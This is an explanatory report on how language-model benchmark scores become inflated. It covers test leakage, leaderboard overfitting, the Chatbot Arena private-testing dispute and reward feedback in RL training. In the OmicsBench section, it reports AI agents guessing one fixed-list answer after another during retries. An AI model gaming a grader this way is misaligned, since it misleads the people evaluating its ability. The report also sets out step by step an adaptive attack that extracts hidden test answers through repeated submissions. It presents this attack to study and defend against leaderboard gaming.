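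Even a private test can leak when evaluators use it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, evaluators have to send the questions there. Many developers offer settings under which they don't store such requests, but outsiders can't check whether they comply. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) advises treating a test as leaked once anyone has sent it to a model over the internet. This rule is very cautious, since a request normally contains the questions without the answers. But a developer could work out the answers later and train on them.

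A model with web access can also find a question and its answer during an attempt, even if neither was in its training data. It may come across them unintentionally while doing ordinary research. A score looks the same whether a developer cheated or overlooked a copied file, so a leak alone is weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Looking for signs of exposure

In the simplest check for test questions in training data, a developer splits each question into short runs of consecutive words, searches the data for the same runs, and removes or reports the matches. This finds copies but misses rewordings and translations, so newer checks also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test questions for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it could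 not detect training text that contained only an answer.

Outsiders can't run such a search without the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 30 models for *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* and reported that the developers of only nine had released the training data or published figures on the overlap.

Test designers can put a long random code, called a marker string, in every test file so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included at least one such document, though that document may have been a page about the marker rather than the test. The method fails when people copy the questions without the code, or when developers don't filter.

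Evaluators can also give a model the first half of a test question and check whether it writes the second half word for word. However, the first half can sometimes contain enough clues for the model to guess the rest. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem in a test of four base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, along with any answer options and the reference answer.

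Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval, and one output included a typo from the original. The researchers also recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
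| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Such a strict rule can miss most of the items a model was exposed to. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems, but ERNIE reproduced only 6% of its items, presumably because the reference solutions differ. The rule can also produce false positives. WinoGrande pairs sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can infer the other. All four models "reproduced" about 13% or 14% of that test.

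Another approach is to alter the questions and see whether the score falls. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. But the altered tasks may simply be harder, and a drop can't show whether a model had seen the test itself or only similar tasks.

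The same researchers found more specific signs of exposure in Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, without giving vocal ranges. When they asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges used in the hidden checks. This case alone is weak evidence, because a model might guess the ranges from general knowledge of choral music. But an AI judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In the study they were replicating, Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task to contradict one of these rules. The model kept following the old rule, which a lucky guess can't easily explain.

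If test problems have dates, evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data cut-off. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* reports that GPT models did much better on coding problems from before the cut-off. This comparison is misleading if the newer problems are harder, and it needs an accurate cut-off date, which later rounds of training can blur. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related test that compares benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release.

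### A newly written twin of the test

The most direct way to estimate the inflation itself is to write a second test of the same kind and difficulty:

**estimated inflation = public score − score on fresh, equally hard tasks**

**standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

Here p₁ is the score on n₁ public tasks and p₂ is the score on n₂ new ones. If a model scores 60% on the invented benchmark and 50% on 200 new tasks, the estimated inflation is 10 points with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 points.

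If the two sets differ in difficulty, the estimate is off by that difference. Evaluators can check for this with a model that can't have seen either set. If that model scores 3 points lower on the new tasks, about 3 of the 10 points are probably due to difficulty.

The best-known twin is GSM1k. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school maths problems, in number of solution steps and size of answers. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Each of two older models whose training data predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

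The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, but this explained only about 36% of the variation, so memorisation seems to be one of several causes. A model with inflated scores could still have real ability. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

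A twin estimate combines every cause of a higher public score, including practice on near-copies of the questions and repeatedly choosing models by their public scores. Choosing models this way can inflate scores even if the models were never exposed to the questions.

### Why exposure is not the same as inflation

In the worst case, nearly all of a model's score comes from training on the test questions. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the test questions of HELM Lite, a set of ten public benchmarks. One model with 69 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was trained on nine of the ten and beat the best public leaderboard score on all nine, including 98% on GSM8K. On the tenth, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 0%, while the leading model scored 97%. The experiment is good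 evidence that cheating on a public test is easy, but it can't show how often developers do it.

At the other extreme, a strong model may gain almost nothing from a leak because it would have answered correctly anyway. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The 2-point difference could easily be chance, and it includes any legitimate benefit from searching.

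Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions and got 95% of those right. It scored 84% on questions where its search results included sites likely to hold the test but it found neither the question nor its answer. If it would also have scored 84% on the leaked questions without seeing their answers, the leaks raised its total score by only about 2.5 points.

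Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no such sites appeared (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance or from differences in question difficulty.

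Marking every leaked question wrong, as in the ERNIE comparison, can greatly overstate the inflation because it assumes the model could not have solved any of them. Suppose a model passes 120 of the 200 tasks in the invented benchmark:

- 80 leaked tasks: 72 passed (90%)
- 120 other tasks: 48 passed (40%)
- score with leaked tasks marked wrong: 48/200 = 24%

If the model would have solved 40% of the leaked tasks without help, its true score is 40% and the inflation is 20 points, not 36. The inflation could be smaller still if the leaked tasks were easier than the rest. For the same reason, ERNIE's fall from first place to last doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models. Its loss of 16.6 points is the most that the detected leaks could have added, though undetected leaks could have added more.

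### Practice on the type of task

A model can also improve on a benchmark by practising the same type of task, without seeing any of the test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one method, which scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trains on the top 10%. Unlike memorised answers, this practice can give a model skills that carry over to new questions.

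Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons. Among the 56 base models they tested, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. They then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both.

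Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the original lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each model on the answer to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models did have an advantage when the same questions were presented in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Since only the format had changed, the newer models had probably had more practice with it.

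These results led to a proposal to give every model the same practice before testing. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put roughly 76% of model pairs in the same order before the practice and 88% after it. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading models. Outsiders also can't retrain most closed models.

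Scores also depend on the choice of practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points with the training set used. In their alternative, a model practises on one solved example and then on the test's own questions without the answers. It gets a reward when its answer matches the most common answer among its attempts. Specialised versions of a maths model scored an average of 27 points higher than the original before this practice, but the gap almost disappeared afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept an advantage.

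Equal practice is more useful for choosing a model to train further than for choosing one to use as it is. A lead gained through practice still helps a user whose tasks resemble the practice. For example, a hospital choosing between two finished products would want to know which gives better answers now.

### Ways to keep questions secret

Encryption is the easiest protection. If test designers publish only encrypted files, web crawlers collect unreadable text. NLP News points out that a single unencrypted copy can undo this protection. Encryption also can't protect answers that were public before the test.

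Keeping a test private blocks most accidental routes into the training data, but it doesn't stop models from saturating the test as they improve. Evaluators also still have to send the questions to the model. A trusted testing environment avoids this by running the model where the questions are kept. On Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, entrants can submit a model that Kaggle runs offline on hidden questions. The developer of a closed model would have to hand over the model, its most valuable asset, so this works mainly for open models unless both sides trust a third party.

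Running a model offline also prevents web search, which many products rely on. Evaluators can provide a fixed collection of documents instead, but they have to choose it carefully because even a restricted collection can contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research seems to search restricted sources such as medical journals. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers when they tested it on MedQA, but they found a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from journal articles.

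Competition organisers can release new questions to every entrant at a set time, or collect questions after entries close. The Konwinski Prize organisers froze competitors' models for three months, then tested them on software problems reported during that time. In another competition, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them, so there were no answers to leak.

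Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, call competitions the gold standard for evaluation. This seems right for preventing leaks, although their examples include an astronomy competition in which file timestamps gave away the answers. Competitions are less suited to tracking progress, because next year's model can't enter this year's competition on equal terms. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss of reproducibility in exchange for results that people can trust.

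### The cost of secrecy and the FrontierMath dispute

When a test is private, outsiders can't look for faulty tasks or check how the graders applied the rules. They have to trust whoever runs the test, including about who has seen the answers.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's private set of difficult maths problems, led to a dispute over OpenAI's access to the test material. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about its role. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have been more transparent. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

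Critics objected that a test isn't independent if the company being tested has the answers. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to choose between versions of a model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, which makes large-scale memorisation unlikely, because a model that had memorised most of the answers would have scored much higher. The drop doesn't prove that the first score was inflated, since the release differed from the December version and Epoch used a different selection of problems.

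Epoch also planned to withhold the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI. For a model that scores 25%, the difference between its scores on those 50 problems and on the other 250 would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, so Epoch could reliably detect inflation only if it made up about 19 or more of the 25 points.

Epoch could have disclosed the funding and access from the start without making the test any less secret. Designers can also publish part of a test, as FACTS Grounding does with half of its questions. Outsiders can then inspect the public half, and comparing scores on the two halves works like a twin test at no extra cost. But this comparison is crude for small benchmarks. With 100 tasks in each half of the invented benchmark, the difference in scores would have a standard error of about 7 points.

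## What happens when developers keep choosing models on the same test

A hidden test can mislead even when no question leaks. Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a coding model, pays $40,000 to run each once on the invented benchmark, and sees only the total scores. The variants are equally good, and each would pass half of an unlimited supply of such tasks. Their scores on these 200 tasks will still differ by chance, and the highest will typically be around 55%. If the developer announces that score, it will overstate the variant's true pass rate by about 5 points.

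### The luck of the best variant

The size of this error depends on the number of variants, the standard error (3.5 points here) and how often the variants pass and fail the same tasks:

**expected inflation = c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)**

Here c is how far above the mean the largest of N random draws from a bell curve falls on average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. ρ is the correlation between two variants' results on the same task.

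| Variants tested | Inflation if errors are independent | Inflation if results correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 8.1 points |

Shared errors reduce the inflation because choosing the best variant exploits only the differences between variants. If the 200 tasks happen to be easy, every variant's score rises, but the developer gains nothing by picking one over another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers similarity between models as one reason why benchmarks remain informative despite heavy use.

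Even identical copies of a model don't share all their errors, because each attempt involves some luck. If luck within tasks makes up 40% of the variance, as assumed earlier for this benchmark, the highest-scoring of ten identical copies will look about 3.4 points better than it is. Five attempts per task would cut the overestimate to about 1.5 points.

In practice, variants also differ in ability, so choosing the top scorer makes sense. Suppose ability and luck each contribute a standard deviation of 2.5 points to the scores of ten variants. The top scorer will be about 5.4 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real. The developer has probably chosen a better-than-average model, but its score is still nearly 3 points too high.

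If a company instead tests ten variants for a dangerous ability and releases the one with the lowest score, that score will probably understate what the released model can do.

### From choosing to adapting

In these examples, the developer trains all the variants before seeing any scores. Developers can do much more damage to a test if they use each score to decide what to try next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill at the task. Suppose a hidden test has 200 yes-or-no questions:

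1. The attacker submits 100 lists of random answers and sees the score of each.
2. About half of the lists score 50% or more by luck. The attacker keeps those and discards the rest.
3. For each question, the attacker takes a majority vote among the lists that remain and submits the result.

Each list that survives agrees with the hidden answers on about 53% of questions, slightly more often than chance. A majority vote among 50 such lists is right about 65% of the time, so the attacker has learned something about the answers without reading the questions.

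| Submissions | Best single list of guesses | Majority vote of the lucky lists | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 65% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 89% | 50% |

Picking the best list inflates the score by an amount that grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Combining lists inflates it faster, with the square root of the number of submissions, until the score nears its maximum.

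Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 answers, using 4,000 of them for the public ranking. They copied the scoring method of the competition platform Kaggle, which at the time published scores to five decimal places. The combined submission did far better than chance on the 4,000 answers but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Honest developers' work can resemble submitting random answers. A team might try 100 small changes to a scaffold, keep every change that raised the score, and combine them. If most of the changes make no real difference, the combined scaffold will mainly fit the quirks of the test.

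### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give participants less information. Under their Ladder method, the organisers publish a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise they repeat that previous best.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and a participant's best score is 50%. Submissions that score 53% and 41% both get the answer "50%". The attacker can no longer tell which lists did slightly better than chance, and the attack depends on that information.

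The margin also limits how often the published score can change. If each increase must be at least 5 points, the score can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions there are. Random guesses change it even less often, because each new record is harder to beat. The attacker therefore learns very little from thousands of submissions, and the test size needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

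A fixed margin is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically. It requires an improvement of one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. On the invented benchmark, that would be about 3.5 points if the submissions' results correlate at 0.5. This version showed only a small bias under the attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

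The Ladder prevents honest participants from seeing real improvements smaller than the margin. It also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### What fresh tests found

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two public tests, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. That year, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both tests, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

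Adaptive overfitting seems an unlikely cause of these drops. Newer models generally lost less than older ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose more, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old tests. Each point of improvement on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

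Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Organisers usually divide the hidden data into a public part, which produces scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Both parts come from the same source, so a lower score on the private part is much less likely to be due to harder data. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of a hundred competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Sculley and colleagues add that the public rankings were a remarkably good guide to the private ones, even with thousands of teams.

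Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test by training 36,000 small models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and chose the best one in two ways, by its score on the test and by its score on separate data. Choosing on the test inflated scores on every benchmark, but the effect was often small compared with other sources of noise. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers chose settings the same way for every model. A comparison is unfair if only one developer tunes on the test, and the researchers cite a case in which a single model tuned this way reached the top ranks of several drug-research leaderboards.

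Ordinary tuning on separate data can also overfit that data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined the results of several earlier studies and found no such overfitting in about 60% of tuning runs.

Several things may explain why the damage was so limited. Competing models often make the same mistakes, as Blum and Hardt saw among the top 50 entries in the photo competition. They also suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

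Large test sets probably helped too. Machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. At a score of 50%, the standard error is then 0.5 points, and the best of 100 equally good models with independent errors would look only 1.3 points too good. On the invented benchmark, the figure is 8.9 points. The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore much less reassuring for agent benchmarks with a few hundred tasks. Fregonara and colleagues included some smaller language tests, and rankings held up there as well, but the settings in that study were drawn at random, and nobody used one score to design the next model.

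### Tests with many rankings

The Ladder protects a test that produces a single ranking, but many language-model benchmarks report separate scores for subjects such as coding, law and mathematics. Users weight these subjects according to their needs, and each set of weights gives its own ranking.

Suppose three models arrive in this order:

| Model | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
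| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 50% |

If only the average counts, B sets a new record and C doesn't, so the organisers have no reason to publish C's score. But C is the best model for a law firm. A leaderboard that serves every user has to publish results for all three, and each published result gives developers more information about the hidden tasks.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how large a test must be in the worst case to reach a given accuracy. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root if there are enough criteria. If submissions rise from a thousand to a million, the logarithm doubles, while the square root becomes about 32 times as large. The number of criteria needed for square-root growth is small, because it grows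 only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users could compare models on only one criterion at a time, it would take about as many criteria as submissions to reach square-root growth.

They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. For each benchmark, they chose two models that tended to fail on different questions and built thousands of routers, which are rules that send each question to one of the two models, in this case at random. They submitted the routers, kept the ones that seemed to do well, and let these vote on which model should answer each question. This is Blum and Hardt's attack with real models in place of random answers. It takes little compute because the routers only reuse answers that the two models have already given.

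Allouah and Duchi divided the questions into three parts, one to choose the two models, one to score the attacker's submissions, and one held out to check the result. They compared two kinds of feedback. With total scores, the attacker saw a result only when a router beat the best total so far. With subject scores, the attacker saw a router's score in every subject unless an earlier entry was at least as good in all of them and better in one.

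| Benchmark | Score gap, subject scores | Score gap, total scores | False winners, subject scores | False winners, total scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

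The score gap is the largest difference between the best published result and the best result on the held-out questions. The figures are high but not extreme, since the gap was smaller in about nine trials out of ten. A false winner is a final router that came first on the questions used for scoring but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

Publishing only clear improvements reduced the share of false winners, but less so with subject scores. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share fell to 8.4% with total scores and 66.8% with subject scores.

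The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make. Allouah and Duchi say their results leave open how often normal development runs into this problem. The results do weaken the argument that language-model benchmarks must be safe because ImageNet was. ImageNet researchers mostly competed on one number, while developers of language models can see which subjects their models did badly on and work on those.

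### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about repeated selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them, and a model rated 11 points above should win about 52%.

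Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

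The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the benefit from a simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

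The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It adds that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test private variants under a policy published in March 2024. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that the simulation mixes up the gain from choosing a better variant, which is a legitimate use of a benchmark, with the gain from luck, which is the only error.

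LMArena has the better case on how much luck can raise a rating. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. By the formula above, the best of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. The two identical copies differed by 17 points, but their ratings were less precise, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Such gaps still do harm, because a company that can publish the higher of two such ratings gains several places without having a better model.

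The defence is weaker where companies adapt to the test. A variant can be better at winning votes on the site without being better at much else. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly downloadable version. More votes would not have corrected the first rating, because voters did prefer the customised model's answers.

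Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from LMArena. When the researchers trained a model on a mix with a large share of LMArena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this result can't show how much a model would gain on LMArena, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

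Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every private result and to set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. The operators chose a different approach:

- **May 2025:** LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for models whose makers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stays until the model has 2,000 new votes after its release.
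- **September 2025:** LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a "preliminary" label for every model that had gone through anonymous testing, however many variants there were.
- **April 2026:** The current rules of Arena, as the site is now called, still allow several private variants, and their makers still get the results privately. If a company previews a model on the site at launch, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

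Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no further change to private testing up to late October 2026.

New votes correct well for luck because voters cast them after the company has made its choice, but they help less if the rating still counts the old votes. If a rating combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, for example, an initial error of 11 points falls only to about 7. The labels also don't show how many variants a company tried, which readers would need to know to judge how lucky the winner might have been.

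### Retries during a single attempt

A model can also adapt to a test while taking it. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 long biology projects, divided into 662 steps. In one mode, the agent submitted each answer only once. In the other, a program told the agent when an answer had failed and allowed up to three attempts, and the best one counted.

Retries raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this gain probably came from agents correcting their work, since an agent that learns of a mistake can go back to the data and check its method. But on steps with a fixed list of possible answers, the researchers saw agents try one option after another. They left 177 such steps out of their detailed analysis of retries. The overall gain still includes those steps, so it probably overstates how much the agents learned from feedback.

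Retries help more when the answer is easy to guess. With four options and no knowledge, an agent has a 25% chance of passing on one try and a 75% chance on three. Three guesses would hardly help if the answer were a long list of genes. Coding tasks fall in between. An agent that learns only that its repair failed has to work out another one, but an agent that sees which check failed and what output it expected may be able to write code for that case alone.

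Such retries are a fair test only if users would have the same feedback. Evaluators can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts by reporting the score after each attempt and running a third mode that allows retries without feedback.

### Ways to protect a hidden test

Limiting submissions is the easiest protection to apply, and Kaggle has long restricted how often teams can submit. It works better against adaptation than against simple selection. In the yes-or-no example, cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 lowers the attacker's score from 89% to 65%. But a developer who picks the best of 10 variants instead of 100 still gets more than half of the score inflation. Limits also fail if participants open extra accounts.

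Organisers can publish less detail. Rounding scores offers weak protection, because Blum and Hardt's attack works in theory even when scores are rounded to the nearest 1/√n, which is about 7 points on a 200-task test. Withholding small improvements, as the Ladder does, is more effective. So is publishing one total without the subject scores, although users then can't find the best model for their own purpose. Allouah and Duchi proved that, with many criteria, even publishing only the name of the leading model doesn't remove the square-root penalty in the worst case.

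Rotating test sets means replacing each test before developers have learned much about it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into development data after a round of use. Developers can then study the old tasks in full, but each new set of 200 coding tasks would cost another $200,000.

The cleanest solution is a final test that developers use once. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the work. Suppose the developer with ten variants splits the invented benchmark in half:

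- **Choosing:** run all ten variants on 100 tasks, at a cost of $20,000.
- **Final test:** run only the winner on the other 100 tasks, at a cost of $2,000.

The final score has a larger standard error, 5 points instead of 3.5, but choosing the winner no longer inflates it. The procedure costs $22,000, compared with $40,000 for running every variant on all 200 tasks. The developer is a little less likely to pick the best variant, because the choice is now based on half as many tasks.

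This seems the best option for a company choosing a model for its own use. It is harder to maintain on a public leaderboard, where new models arrive every week and each published result can influence the next. Organisers could use one set of tasks for everyday scores and a second, secret set for occasional checks on the top models. They could also require companies to say how many variants they tested. A reader who knows that a score of 55% came from the best of ten similar variants can subtract about 4 points to correct for that selection.

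The 100 secret tasks work as a final test only if the developer accepts the result. If the winning model does badly and the developer goes back to improve it, the tasks have become part of the selection process, and replacing them would cost $100,000.

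## The same limits when evaluations are used as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, evaluation scores serve as rewards, and a program updates the model after every batch of scores. The model therefore adapts to the grader far more often than it would if developers used the same test repeatedly to compare finished variants and decided by hand what to change.

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tasks like those in the invented benchmark. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), works like this:

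1. The model attempts a task eight times, and the grader gives each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
2. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts pass, each pass gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.
3. The program adjusts the model so that the text of the passing attempts becomes more likely and the text of the failing ones less likely.
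4. The updated model attempts the next tasks.

Training may already be the main use of scored tasks. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these tasks. An employee of a company that sells them estimated that customers ask for training material 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

### How much one result can teach

A pass-or-fail result is more informative when it is harder to predict. If a model passes a share p of its attempts, the average information per attempt, in bits, is:

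**information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At $20 per attempt, a bit therefore costs $20 at a 50% pass rate and about $250 at 1%.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about 3 bits later. An attempt at a long task can use a million tokens and produce only a single pass or fail, so rewards provide roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation. According to the essay, these figures are upper limits, and much of what pre-training teaches has little value.

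In practice, models often learn quickly from rewards. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points to large gains after as few as ten updates. Its explanation, which it calls speculative, is that a reward is entirely about the task, while most of the information in pre-training is unrelated to it. If so, the small amount of information in a reward is a bigger problem for teaching a model something new than for improving a skill it already partly has.

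Developers can also give richer feedback than a final score. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a method for correcting single mistakes that its coding model, Composer, makes in attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One bad tool call among hundreds would barely change the final reward. With this method, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake. It records the model's new probabilities for the next words, then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

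### Waiting for results

Feedback also takes time. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) calls the delay between a model's output and the verdict on it the feedback information loop. The Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each trained on about five million games or problems, with verdicts in under a second. If each verdict took an hour, a million of them in sequence would take 114 years.

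Parallel runs reduce this a great deal. The number of evaluations that fit into a period is:

**M = kB/τ**

Here k is the number of evaluations running at once, B is the total time and τ is the time each one takes.

| Time per evaluation | A million in sequence | A million, 1,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 42 days |
| 1 week | about 19,000 years | 19 years |

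The paper's table gives 114 years for a million data points, but its text gives the same figure for a million batches. A batch can contain thousands of attempts run in parallel, and the five million for DeepSeek-R1 are problems, not batches. The 114-year figure therefore greatly overstates the delay for anyone who can run many evaluations at once.

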